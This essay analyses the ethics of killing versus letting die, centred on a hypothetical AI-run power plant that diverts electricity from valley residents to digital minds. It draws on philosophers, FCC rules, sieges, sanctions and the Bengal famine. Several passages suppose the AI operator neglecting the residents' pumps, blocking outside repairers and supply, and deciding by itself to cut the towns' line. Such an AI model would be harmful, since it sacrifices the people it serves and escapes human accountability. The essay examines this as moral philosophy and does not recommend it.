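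Foot's verdicts on taking the parts and dismantling the pumps are hard to accept for the same reason as her verdict on seizing the generators. Woollard suggests that Foot could revise them by saying that someone who removes a barrier belonging to the victim sustains the harmful sequence, since it would otherwise have stopped without any contribution from him. Dismantling the residents' pumps would then count as doing harm.

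McMahan and Woollard apply a different test from Quinn's to the operator who converts the grid. They consider whose power it is, and because the operator has to keep generating it, the operator seems merely to allow the deaths. Quinn considers what the operator did, and rebuilding a grid is plainly an action, which suggests that the operator does harm. But one could also say that supplying the new current explains the deaths only by explaining why the operator no longer supplies the old one. The operator would then resemble the doctor who treats one patient while another dies, and would merely allow the deaths. Quinn's account doesn't make clear which description to use.

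### Where action and inaction mislead

The locked gate is a simpler example of this problem. The operator acts if it locks the pumphouse gate on the morning the mechanics arrive, but does nothing if the gate was already locked and it ignores their knocking. It is hard to believe that this difference could decide whether the operator kills 10,000 people.

Ending repairs can also take a lot of work. The operator might rewrite its schedules, close a depot and drive its repair machines across the valley to the computers. In a similar example from Woollard, someone ducks out of the way of a missile, and it hits the person behind him. He acts, but he merely allows the harm because he only stops shielding that person with his own body. The operator likewise only stops using its own machines to protect the residents.

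Neglect can also be as deliberate as demolition, even if we call it letting die. The operator could choose the date of the last service, calculate when the last pump will fail and order new computers for that week. If nobody else can repair the pumps, the deaths are as certain as if the operator had sent a demolition crew.

The operator's reason for stopping repairs may make its conduct much worse. Suppose the repair machines use 50 kW, enough to run 500 digital minds. Stopping repairs to save that power is callous. But if the operator stops them to get the 10 MW that the residents use, it is counting on their deaths, like the man in Rachels's example who watches his cousin drown.

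Automation complicates Quinn's verdict further. His train case implies that an operator kills the residents if it lets its scrap-collecting robots strip the pumps because it wants the copper. But if a scheduling program stops sending repair machines, neither the program nor the operator has acted on the pumps, so leaving the program running seems to be letting the residents die, even if the operator is just as pleased with the result.

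### Keeping other repairers out

If the operator only stops doing repairs, the residents lose its help but keep their pumps, their parts and the chance to find another mechanic. If they could train their own mechanics in four months, they would finish before the first pump failed, and nobody would have to die. An operator that keeps mechanics out takes away that chance. It could therefore be entitled to stop doing repairs without being entitled to stop anyone else from doing them.

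McMahan's conditions concern removing protection, so the table extends his test to preventing protection from being put in place. The extension seems reasonable because someone who holds the firefighter back until the jumper hits the ground behaves much like the enemy who pulls the net away. On Woollard's account, the residents' say over their own pumps should include letting a mechanic work on them. Hanser would call blocking such help preventing people from being saved.

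If the operator owns the pumphouse, it can reply that it is only keeping people off its property. Woollard's account might then classify the refusal to let them in as allowing harm. But an owner's privileged say over its property isn't absolute, and opening a door requires almost nothing of the operator. This refusal would be much harder to justify than a refusal to do the repairs.

An operator can also stop repairers without a gate. It might refuse to share a manual, which looks like withholding help, or it might send the pumps a software update that makes them reject any part it hasn't approved. The update interferes with machines the residents own, so on Woollard's account it is closer to taking their spare parts than to refusing to share a manual.

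### How much upkeep the residents can demand

If the operator gave the residents the pumps, the pumps are like solar panels that still need servicing. Dismantling a newly serviced pump takes at least six months of water from the residents, while refusing the next service only withholds future help. The pump is therefore self-sustaining on McMahan's test for the next few months, but not for the next few years.

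Servicing a pump doesn't make the operator the provider of everything the pump does. A mechanic who looks after a taxi may stop repairing it, but if he removes the engine, he is doing more than withdrawing his labour. Who built the pumps seems to matter less than who owns them now. If the residents' grandparents built them and later sold them to the operator, the operator would become the provider, as the buyer of a power plant seems to. If the operator then dismantled the pumps, it would be letting the residents die, unless the sale left them with a right to the water.

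If the operator could have supplied simple pumps that the residents could repair, but chose ones that only it could service, it also shares responsibility for their need, much as it would if it had persuaded them to scrap their generators.

It also matters what the residents paid for. If they bought only the pumps, they may not have been promised repairs. If they paid in advance for servicing, an operator that stops early cheats them but, as with prepaid electricity, still only lets them die. But if their payments went into a repair fund held in trust for them, an operator that spends the fund on computers is doing harm on Woollard's account, because the money belongs to the residents.

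Even a strong duty of upkeep has limits. The 50 kW for repairs is one six-hundredth of the plant's output, or 5 W per resident, which seems a moderate sacrifice for so many lives. If all but 50 residents moved away and the repairs still took 50 kW, they would use 1 kW per resident, equal to each person's whole power supply. The operator might then reasonably close the wells and bring water by tanker, but it couldn't reasonably leave the last 50 people with nothing.

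### Permission to stop a service

Governments often require companies that supply essential services to get permission before they stop service. A utility commonly has a monopoly in its area and special rights to run pipes or wires across other people's land. In return, it accepts a duty to keep serving its customers, who can't quickly find another supplier.

American telephone carriers have such a duty under section 214(a) of the Communications Act. They need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community. Congress added this requirement in 1943. According to the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), its purpose is to keep communities from losing a service without adequate safeguards for the public interest.

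The law treats equipment differently. A carrier may replace its copper lines with fibre without permission as long as the service continues, but it has to give notice. By 2015, the FCC had heard many complaints that carriers were letting copper lines deteriorate without announcing that they had abandoned them. The FCC's *Technology Transitions, Policies and Rules Governing Retirement of Copper Loops* (2015) called this "de facto retirement" and required notice of it too. The rule covered lines that a carrier made inoperable "through acts of commission or omission", so it applied whether the carrier cut a line or let it deteriorate.

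Verizon, a large carrier, asked the FCC to exempt companies that met a statewide standard for faults. The FCC refused, because a good average could hide large clusters of bad copper lines. An average would be even less useful in the valley. If the operator counted all 210,000 residents and digital minds, it could cut off every resident and still supply more than 95% of its users.

The FCC abolished the rule on neglect two years later, although CWA, the telecommunications workers' union, wanted to keep it as a deterrent. The commission reasoned in *Accelerating Wireline Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2017) that once neglect amounts to retirement, it is too late to give advance notice. It added that a carrier with no plans for a new network would lose customers if it didn't maintain the old one. Carriers still needed permission if customers would lose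 service altogether.

The argument about customers holds only if the carrier wants to keep them. If the valley's operator would rather use the power for digital minds, losing the residents won't deter it from neglecting their pumps. The FCC's point about timing is stronger, and it suggests that a rule against neglect should require inspections while the pumps still work.

In March and May 2025, FCC staff relaxed several of the notice and permission requirements, some for two years. The commission adopted permanent changes on 26 March 2026. Carriers still need permission to end a service, but a qualifying application succeeds automatically on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. A carrier replacing an old voice service qualifies if it certifies that at least one of five types of replacement, such as mobile or internet telephony, is available throughout the area. The order also overrides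 conflicting state rules. It was due to take effect on 20 May 2026, but according to the Federal Register (2026), the FCC delayed several sections indefinitely, including the revised application procedure.

In the *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman defended the changes on grounds of cost, saying that one provider alone reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers. This is the same problem as the valley's last 50 residents, on a much larger scale. The FCC's answer is similar too. It lets carriers drop the old service if customers can get another.

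By the same reasoning, the valley's operator could dismantle the pumps, with their owners' consent, once it had piped water to every house from another source. But it would need permission to let the pumps decay without a replacement. The rule would therefore be stricter about some neglect than about some demolition, because it protects the water supply rather than the equipment.

Converting the grid also raises the question of whether people can use the replacement. The FCC's main test from 2016 covered whether a new telephone service would work with key applications, as well as whether it was good enough. A similar test in the valley would check whether the pumps still ran on the new current. The 2026 rule puts more weight on whether a replacement is available, and a grid that reached every house could pass a test of availability even if none of the pumps could run on it.

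A duty to keep serving people doesn't by itself make stopping the service a form of killing, and the carrier still owns its lines. But an operator with such a duty can't defend itself by saying that it may do as it likes with its own property.

### The water system in Jackson, Mississippi

The city of Jackson, Mississippi, owned and ran a water system that served about 160,000 people and failed after years of neglect. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight of State Enforcement* (2024), the pipes broke more than 7,300 times from 2017 through 2021, an average of 55 breaks a year for every 100 miles of pipe. The industry benchmark is no more than 15. One line had been leaking four to five million gallons a day since 2016.

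In February 2021, freezing weather caused the whole water system to fail, and tens of thousands of customers had no safe drinking water for several weeks. In August 2022, floods stopped a treatment plant from producing drinkable water, leaving around 150,000 people with none. The weather set off both failures, but the system was already in very poor condition. Inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found in 2020 that crews were repairing five or six lines a day. The city never decided to end repairs, but the repairs it made were not enough.

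The inspector general found that the state health department hadn't consistently enforced the law on drinking water and that the EPA didn't know how bad things were until its 2020 inspection. Newsday's *Water crisis in Mississippi capital developed during failures in oversight, watchdog says* quotes the finding that the health department's failures "allowed issues to compound over time". In an earlier report, the inspector general's office blamed the city for failing to maintain the system, according to Willson (2024) in *EPA watchdog lays out blame in Jackson, Miss., water crisis*. Grist reports that city officials blamed the state for rejecting their repeated requests for money, while the state blamed the city's management.

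On all four accounts, a city that does too few repairs allows harm, and so do regulators who fail to make it do more. The dispute over money is harder to classify. Grist also reports that a watchdog group found Mississippi had routed federal funds away from Jackson for years while EPA regulators ignored it. The state withheld aid if it was free to spend the money elsewhere. But if the money was already Jackson's, diverting it was more like taking the spare parts from the pumphouse, which could be doing harm on Woollard's account.

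On 29 November 2022, a court-appointed manager took over the system. The owner had failed, and the court put someone else in charge rather than keeping repairers out. The valley could adopt a similar rule that required an operator that stopped servicing the pumps to give the keys, manuals and software to anyone willing to do the work. This would demand much less of the operator than servicing the pumps for ever, but it would save the residents only if someone else could repair the pumps in time.

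## Sieges, blockades and sanctions

An operator that won't repair the residents' pumps withholds its own help, while one that turns other mechanics away deprives them of someone else's. The same difference matters when people live on goods from outside, which an agent can cut off in three ways:

- It can refuse to sell its own goods.
- It can stop other suppliers from selling theirs.
- It can stop people from leaving, or from producing what they need for themselves.

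Suppose the valley's 10,000 residents buy their 10 MW from the AI-run plant a month at a time. Neighbouring towns could send them 6 MW over a separate line and have room for 3,000 of them. The operator stops selling and uses the power for 100,000 more digital minds. If it does nothing else, 6,000 residents live on the towns' power, 3,000 move away and 1,000 die. If it also cuts the towns' line, 7,000 die. If it closes the roads as well, all 10,000 die.

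McMahan and Woollard don't discuss this case, but their accounts imply the same verdicts. On both accounts, the operator lets the first 1,000 die, because it owned the power and had to keep generating it. It kills the 6,000 who could have lived on the towns' power, because it neither provided nor owned that power. It also kills the 3,000 who had somewhere to go, because it interfered with the residents themselves.

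Foot's contrast between aid and non-interference explains why only the refusal to sell resembles withheld aid. The residents are asking for the operator's electricity when they ask it to keep selling, but for nothing it owns when they ask it to leave the line and the roads alone.

Closing the roads also undermines the operator's defence for refusing to sell. Someone who locks a man in a cellar and doesn't feed him can't excuse himself by saying the food was his own, because locking the man in put him in danger.

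Threats are harder to classify. The operator might leave the towns' line intact but announce that it will never again trade with anyone who supplies the valley. It is only threatening to withhold its own goods, as in an ordinary boycott. But if the towns can't survive without its trade, the threat stops the residents' supply as surely as cutting the line would.

### When there is only one supplier

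The operator's refusal to sell is as deadly as a blockade for the 1,000 residents whom nobody else can supply or take in. One might conclude that a sole supplier of something essential kills people when it refuses to sell.

Being the only one who can help doesn't usually have this effect. If one person walks past a drowning child on an empty beach, he has a stronger duty to help than he would in a crowd, but he still lets the child die. Nozick gave a commercial example, a medical researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. He didn't think the researcher made anyone worse off by buying the ingredients, since others could still get them. (A plant that had taken the valley's only river would raise the separate question of who may claim unowned resources.)

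How the supplier became the only one matters more. If the towns never had any power to spare, the operator is like the person on the beach. If the operator cut their line last year and stops selling to them this year, its refusal completes an earlier attack. If it bought the line to close it, it is like the enemy who buys the net while the jumper is in the air.

Israel's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Al-Bassiouni v. Prime Minister* (2008), a case about cuts to the fuel and electricity that Israel supplied to Gaza. It allowed the cuts because it accepted the state's assurance that enough would remain for essential humanitarian needs. But it held that Israel had some duty to supply Gaza, partly because it controlled the border crossings and partly because years of military rule had left Gaza almost completely dependent on Israeli electricity. Neither reason would apply to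 a supplier that people depended on only because no one else had built a power plant.

### Sieges and the right to leave

Besieging armies stop others from bringing food into a city and often stop the inhabitants from getting out. They seldom have food of their own to withhold. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer (1977) asks who is responsible when the inhabitants starve. He discusses the Roman siege of Jerusalem, where the general Titus is said to have seen the bodies and called God to witness that this was not his doing. Titus blamed the rebels who refused to surrender.

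Walzer doesn't accept this excuse. A besieging army expects civilians to starve before the defending soldiers, who usually have first claim on the food. It also expects the sight of dying civilians to make the city's leaders give in, so the deaths are the means by which the siege works. In *Civilian Starvation*, Claire Thomas (2005) likewise argues that starvation tactics affect civilians first, and concludes that such tactics are unjust unless an army can confine them to a small area containing only military personnel.

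For Walzer, the besieger's responsibility depends largely on whether civilians can leave. If he offers them free passage, those who stay have chosen to share the defenders' risks, but if he forces them to stay, he is responsible for their deaths. Walzer cites a rule of Jewish law, recorded by Maimonides, that an army may surround a city on only three sides, so that people can escape. Walzer admits that this makes a siege less effective, because a city with fewer people to feed can hold out longer, but he thinks besiegers have to accept this.

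According to The Past's *War Classics*, Wilhelm von Leeb, who commanded the German forces besieging Leningrad, threatened to shoot civilians who tried to escape through his lines. After the war, an American military tribunal held that this order was not criminal under the law of the time.

Walzer's view of the people who stay is open to doubt, because he generally holds that civilians keep their immunity from attack unless they do something to lose it, and staying at home hardly seems enough. In *A Response* (Walzer, 1997), which returns to sieges, he conceded Theodore Koontz's criticism that his theory of noncombatant immunity was inconsistent.

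The doubt is greater in the valley, where the residents aren't defending anything. Leaving the roads open would save the 3,000 who have somewhere to go. It wouldn't entitle the operator to cut the towns' line, just as a thief isn't entitled to take a family's generator in winter because they could have moved.

### The ban on starvation

Rules issued to the Union army under Abraham Lincoln allowed it to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", and The Hindu reports that the US Department of Defense didn't formally renounce this position until 2015. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids destroying, removing or disabling things they need to survive, such as crops and drinking-water installations, in order to deny people sustenance, "whatever the motive". Exceptions include supplies that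 only soldiers use.

The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), made such starvation a war crime in international conflicts. A person commits it by intentionally depriving civilians of things they need to survive, as a method of warfare, including by wilfully blocking relief. It is a crime even if nobody dies. In 2019 the member states approved an amendment covering civil wars, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

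Lawyers disagree about whether a besieging army commits the crime of starvation if it wants to starve enemy soldiers but knows that civilians will starve too. Tom Dannenbaum (2022), in *Siege Starvation*, describes one view that the army must be trying to use the civilians' suffering as a weapon, and another that it need only know the deprivation will make them starve. In *Criminalizing Starvation in an Age of Mass Deprivation in War*, he rejects the first view and argues that the crime consists mainly in depriving people, rather than in the result.

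Dannenbaum also asks why starving civilians is wrong in a different way from shooting them. Some defenders of sieges argue that starvation is less bad because it is slow, which leaves time for the city to surrender or for someone to prevent the worst. He replies that the slowness makes it like torture. Hunger gradually turns people's biological needs against their political commitments and even their love for one another, until they can no longer act on what matters most to them. A parent who at first gives her food to her children might eventually take theirs.

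If Dannenbaum is right, an operator that starves the valley over several months wrongs the residents in a way that the death toll doesn't measure. This could be true even if the operator only lets them die, since hunger would affect them the same way whoever owned the food. But his comparison with torture is strongest where the deprivation is meant to break people's will, and an operator that wants their power may not care what they decide.

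### The Gaza warrants

The most prominent test of the ban is the ICC's Gaza cases. On 21 November 2024, the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. According to Hindustan Times' *Over France, into Manhattan* (2026), the alleged offences include starvation as a method of warfare, murder and persecution, from at least 8 October 2023 to at least 20 May 2024. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men knowingly deprived Gaza's civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity. Netanyahu has called the claim of a deliberate starvation policy "ridiculous", and Israel denies that the court has jurisdiction.

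The court's press release is relevant to the distinction between killing and letting die. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that civilians who died because of the shortages, including malnourished children, were victims of murder, though they weren't satisfied that the evidence met every element of extermination, which the prosecutor had also alleged. The murder finding is preliminary and rests on a low standard of proof. It also doesn't show how the judges would treat a supplier that only stopped selling, because Israel both supplied some of Gaza's electricity and water and controlled most of the crossings through which others could send goods.

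The starvation charge has not come close to trial. In April 2025, appeals judges told the lower chamber to reconsider Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction. In December, they voted three to two to reject another challenge, over whether the prosecutor should have notified Israel again after October 2023, Just Security, a law and policy forum, reports. In July 2026, member states dismissed Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had sought the warrants, over disputed allegations of sexual assault. Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026) complained in August that his deputies had shown no sign of seeking to confirm the charges, the next step. One deputy told CNN in September that the case was still proceeding, according to Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026). The jurisdiction challenge was still pending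 then. By 21 November 2026, neither man had been brought to The Hague, according to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер* (2026).

### Whether sanctions are sieges

The United States' sanctions on the ICC itself show how sanctions can combine refusing to supply with blocking supply. According to the Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026), such measures typically bar American companies from working with the target, and those announced on 9 October could also punish other companies that serve the court. A government withholds its own goods when it stops its agencies from selling them, but private companies' goods don't belong to it. It might reply that it acts for its citizens as a team, but that wouldn't justify threatening foreign firms. Freezing a country's reserves goes further, because the money already belongs to that country.

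Joy Gordon argued in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999) that broad economic sanctions are a modern form of siege. Both deprive a whole population to pressure its rulers, and both fall hardest on children, the old and the sick, while the rulers and the army are the last to go without. She didn't think governments could call the suffering a side effect, because sanctions are often meant to change the rulers' minds by harming the population.

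George Lopez replied that sanctions can be designed as precise instruments, and that the worst cases don't discredit the rest. James Pattison argues in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) that sanctions need not be indiscriminate, and that those who impose them need not intend the harm or use innocent people's suffering as a means. He thinks sanctions can be better than both doing nothing and going to war. Cécile Fabre defends some sanctions in *Economic Statecraft* (2018) as a way to protect human rights. Walzer, in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, accepts that stopping ships to enforce an embargo is an act of war in international law, but thinks containing Iraq was much easier to justify than invading it.

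These replies work best for arms embargoes and for freezing the assets of particular officials. They don't show that an embargo on a whole economy differs much from a siege, and Walzer himself thought it should have been possible to spare Iraq's food and medicine. They don't support the valley's operator either, because the residents aren't violating anyone's rights, so cutting them off can't be a way of making them stop.

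### How many people sanctions kill

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, *The Lancet Global Health*) estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with 564,258 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). The study compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and used several statistical methods to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that prompt them. Sanctions raised mortality by about 9% among children under five and by 2.4% among people aged 60 to 80. The annual total covers 2010 to 2021, according to *Every year, sanctions kill more people than wars* (Vračar, 2025). It is more than five times the number of people killed each year in direct combat, and roughly equal to all deaths from war once civilian casualties are included.

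The estimate comes from a statistical model rather than a count of deaths. Governments usually impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, and no adjustment can rule out that the trouble caused some of the deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues also found no statistical evidence of an effect for UN sanctions, whereas Jerg Gutmann and two co-authors estimated in 2021 that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, more than American ones did. An exact total is hard to trust when two careful studies disagree about which sanctions are deadliest. Two of the three researchers who produced the estimate work for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, which called sanctions "immoral and indefensible" when it announced the results. That is a reason to want independent replication, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

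Iraq is another reason for caution. The UN imposed a nearly complete trade embargo in 1990. A 1999 UNICEF survey, carried out with the Iraqi government, found that under-five mortality in the centre and south had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had before, and critics of the embargo cited this figure for years.

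Surveys conducted after the 2003 invasion asked about the same period and found no large, lasting rise in child mortality. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed them in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 results. The embargo still impoverished many people, and the government's food rations may have prevented worse. Gordon's comparison with sieges doesn't depend on the half-million figure, but any judgement about whether the embargo was proportionate does.

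### When the operator demands nothing

Sieges and sanctions are usually meant to make someone do something, and they can end when that person does it. If the valley's operator only wants power for digital minds, it has no demand that the residents could meet. They can't surrender, so the argument that slow starvation leaves time for a way out doesn't apply to them.

The operator also wouldn't need the residents to suffer. A besieging army relies on hungry civilians to put pressure on the defenders, but the diversion would work just as well if all the residents had already moved away. Walzer's complaint that besiegers use civilian deaths as a means therefore doesn't apply. This makes the operator's motives less like a besieger's, but it doesn't make cutting the towns' line a case of letting die, because the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't generally depend on intention.

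Free exit also has the opposite effect in the valley. Each person who leaves a besieged city helps it hold out, whereas each resident who leaves the valley frees 1 kW for the operator. The operator would therefore have good reason to keep the roads open and even to pay for buses. If it closed the roads, it would probably be for an unrelated reason, such as reserving them for automated freight. The 3,000 people with somewhere to go would be just as trapped, and the operator would still kill them.

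The ban on starvation would be of little use to the residents. Even on Dannenbaum's broader reading, starvation is a crime only as a method of warfare, and there might be no war. Extermination, which includes depriving people of food in order to destroy part of a population, can be committed in peacetime. But it must be part of an attack on civilians, and a diversion made out of indifference might not count as one. The ICC can try only human beings. It could prosecute people who directed the operator, but if AI systems had decided by themselves to cut the line, there might be nobody to try.

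## Outbidding people for what they need

If a buyer's higher offer raises the price of the valley's electricity beyond what the residents can pay, the residents die, even though the buyer hasn't cut any power lines or closed any roads.

Economists call this kind of effect a pecuniary externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on third parties through prices. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, contrasts it with a real externality. Someone who buys petrol and burns it on a joyride imposes a real externality by adding to global warming, which harms people whatever happens to the price of petrol. If her purchase empties the pump and the next driver goes without, the externality is pecuniary, and Wilkinson calls the harm a market harm.

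Buying a good can take more money from its other buyers than the purchaser spends. In the standard model of supply and demand, spending an extra amount S on a good transfers about S / (e_s + |e_d|) from its other buyers to its sellers, where the elasticities e_s and e_d measure how strongly the quantities supplied and demanded respond to the price. If neither responds much, the transfer is large. Wilkinson calculates that each extra $10 spent on quinoa costs its other consumers at least $13.90 on average and gives its producers the same amount. He thinks this transfer does good overall, because quinoa farmers in Peru and Bolivia are typically poorer than the people who buy their crop. In the valley, the plant can't produce more than 30 MW and the residents can't live on less than 10 MW, so a new buyer can raise the price a great deal. That could enrich the residents if they are selling the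 power, or ruin them if someone else is.

### The valley auction

Suppose the plant sells its electricity to whoever pays most. Each resident needs 24 kWh a day, which costs $4.80 at $0.20 per kWh. Then buyers who want to run more digital minds enter the market, and the price rises to $0.50. The same electricity now costs $12, so a resident with $10 a day can't pay for it.

A digital mind doesn't have to be rich to outbid a resident for electricity, because it needs only 2.4 kWh a day, which costs $1.20 at the new price. A resident who spends his whole $10 on electricity can offer at most about $0.42 per kWh for the amount he needs, and any mind that earns more than $1 a day can match that.

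Now suppose the residents own the plant in equal shares. If we ignore its running costs, selling all 30 MW at $0.50 brings in $360,000 a day, or $36 for each resident. Each of them can spend $12 on electricity and still have $24 left. The price may rise further when the residents keep buying, since that leaves less for everyone else, but a higher price can't hurt them because each resident owns 3 kW and uses 1 kW, so he sells more than he buys.

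The residents wouldn't need to own the whole plant. If each resident also has $10 a day from other sources, a 5.6% share is enough when the price is $0.50. At $1.00 they need 19.4%, and a third is enough however high the price goes. The residents live if they own the plant and die if they don't, even though the other bidders can behave in exactly the same way in both cases.

### Whether fair competition wrongs anyone

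John Stuart Mill thought that people who lose a fair competition have no right to be spared the loss. In a passage from *On Liberty* that Wilkinson quotes, Mill accepts that whoever wins a contest benefits from other people's disappointment, but he thinks people in general are better off if they can pursue their aims without worrying about this. Judith Jarvis Thomson gives the example of someone who invents a cheap way to make lace by machine the day before her rival takes a cupboardful of lace to market. The rival's lace loses value, but the inventor hasn't infringed any of the rival's rights. Ronald Dworkin adds that nobody could begin to lead a life if this sort of harm were forbidden.

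On this view, the residents never had a right to buy electricity at $0.20. Such a right would have to restrict every other buyer, since the price stays low only if other people don't bid it up. The residents may also have outbid someone themselves, such as a farmer in the next valley who could pay only $0.15 to run his irrigation pumps and so couldn't water his fields.

Wilkinson replies that the examples are unrepresentative. Little is at stake in them, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same thing to the winner. But the price of a staple food can determine whether poor people eat, and they usually can't do comparable harm to the rich people who outbid them.

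The valley shares some of the features that make Thomson's example seem harmless. If the extra minds already exist and will die without electricity, they gain at least as much as the residents lose, and the residents would gladly outbid them. The main difference is that those who are outbid die. If the minds don't exist yet, the residents are competing with whoever wants to create them, who will usually lose much less than a life if they don't get the electricity.

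Wilkinson's conclusion is also fairly modest. He argues that people shouldn't buy goods such as wheat and rice, at least when they have a less harmful alternative they like just as much. His argument gives the bidders a reason to look for electricity elsewhere, but it doesn't show that outbidding the residents counts as killing them. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, a reply to Wilkinson and to a similar argument by Richard Endörfer, maintains that such price effects should be left alone.

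Economists usually ignore pecuniary externalities because these don't make a market inefficient. An outcome is efficient in this sense if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. By this standard, the outcome in the valley could be efficient even with 10,000 people dead, since saving them would have made the seller or the winning bidders worse off.

### Prices and deaths in Bengal

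The best-known argument that high prices can kill people concerns the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry put the death toll at about 1.5 million, but Sen (1981) argues in *Poverty and famines* that the inquiry's own method implies about three million. Many of the victims died in epidemics that followed the famine.

The inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen replies that the supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But people could now get much less rice for what they had to sell. The wholesale price in Calcutta rose from 13 to 14 rupees per maund (about 82 lb) in December 1942 to over 30 rupees in May 1943 and 37 in August. Wages rose much less. In part of Birbhum district, the price of rice in May 1943 was 5.6 times its level in December 1941, while an unskilled labourer's daily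 wage was only 1.35 times as high, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice. By summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it once had.

In Sen's formula, someone who can sell a quantity q of something at price p can buy at most qp / p_f of food, where p_f is the price of food. A resident with $10 a day could buy 50 kWh at $0.20 but only 20 kWh at $0.50, which is 4 kWh less than he needs. For people who grow their own food, the two prices are the same and cancel out, so they can always eat what they grow. Sen says rice producers therefore couldn't have suffered the fall in buying power that labourers and barbers did. Residents who own the plant are protected in the same way.

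In Sen's account, the government also bid against the poor for rice, alongside rich individuals. It wanted to keep wartime Calcutta supplied, and public and private schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees there and their dependants. In March 1943, after attempts to obtain rice at controlled prices had largely failed, buying at market prices resumed in the countryside, and rice there became much more expensive. The famine was mostly rural, and people in Calcutta saw it mainly when starving villagers walked into the city.

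Critics doubt that demand can explain so much. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* questions whether good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of grain at least fourfold for 60 million people. It adds that part of neighbouring Orissa, hit by the same cyclone, also had a famine but not the same inflation. If the critics are right, Bengal really was short of food, though what people could pay still helped decide who starved. The valley is a purer example of outbidding than Bengal, since the plant produces as much as ever.

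Bronner's distinction between two senses of "causing death" applies here. Many labourers would have lived if other people hadn't bought so much rice, but none of this shows that the buyers killed anyone. It is a further question whether buying the rice counts as doing harm or allowing it.

### The bidder, the seller and the rules

The residents die only if someone makes the winning bid, the plant's owner accepts it, and the law lets an auction decide who gets the electricity. Foot, Quinn, McMahan and Woollard mostly discuss more direct cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts to this one.

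If the seller owns the plant, McMahan's and Woollard's accounts imply that it lets the residents die, as it would if it refused to sell to them at any price.

The bidder persuades the seller to stop supplying the residents, but doesn't remove anything from them. Suppose someone persuades the firefighter in Burning Building to move his net to another building. If the firefighter only lets the jumper die, it would be odd to say that the person who persuaded him kills the jumper. Woollard's account also seems to imply that the bidder merely allows harm, because tomorrow's electricity doesn't belong to the residents. On Foot's account, and probably on Barry and Øverland's, the bidder at most enables the deaths.

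The bidder seems to do harm by Quinn's test, because the bidder's most direct contribution to the deaths is making the bid, which is an action. The bidder differs from the doctor who treats one patient while another dies, because the doctor's action explains her own failure to help, while the bid explains someone else's. But if the bidder does harm, so does anyone who buys the last loaf in a shop or gets a job that another applicant badly needed. Quinn would have to accept this or explain why some actions that work through other people's choices don't count.

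The seller's choice may not be enough to clear the bidder. Lawyers often say that another person's free and informed decision breaks the chain of causation, but someone who hires an assassin isn't excused because the assassin was free to refuse. The purpose of the payment seems to matter more. An ordinary bidder wants the electricity and would be just as happy if the residents found some elsewhere. A bidder that instead paid the seller to cut off the houses and leave the 10 MW unused would be like someone who bribes a lifeguard to stay in his chair while an enemy drowns. Many people would call that murder, even though the lifeguard only lets the swimmer die.

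Automation makes the seller's choice less visible. If the plant's software accepts the highest bids every hour, nobody decides on a particular day to cut off the residents. But the seller, not the bidder, still controls the supply. The seller owns the electricity, chose to sell it this way, and could set the software to hold back 10 MW.

Whoever set the rules could also have protected the residents. If the residents had always bought electricity in an open market, a government that didn't reserve any for them would be failing to help. But if the law had guaranteed each of them 24 kWh a day at $0.20, repealing the guarantee to make way for the auction would take something away from them, which on Woollard's account would probably be doing harm.

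The form of protection matters too. The government could give each resident the missing $2 a day, but the payment would fall short if the other bidders then raised the price to $1.00. A right to 24 kWh would be enough at any price.

### The right of necessity

The government both sets the rules and enforces them. If a resident runs a cable from the plant to his freezing house, the police will disconnect it. Many philosophers have thought that a person in his position may take what he needs. Thomas Aquinas held that someone in urgent need who takes another person's goods to stay alive isn't stealing. Hugo Grotius defended a similar but limited right in the seventeenth century. He thought the person must first try every other way of meeting the need, may not take from an owner whose need is equally great, and should repay the owner if he can.

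Sen quotes a report from March 1943 that rice looting had become frequent in one part of Bengal. By Grotius's standards, a starving labourer could take rice from a merchant's full warehouse but not from a family that had just enough for itself. Similarly, the residents could take their 10 MW if it would otherwise go to creating new minds, or to running minds that the operator could safely pause, though they would owe the seller for it. If existing minds would die without the electricity, their need would be as great as the residents', and the right of necessity wouldn't let the residents take it.

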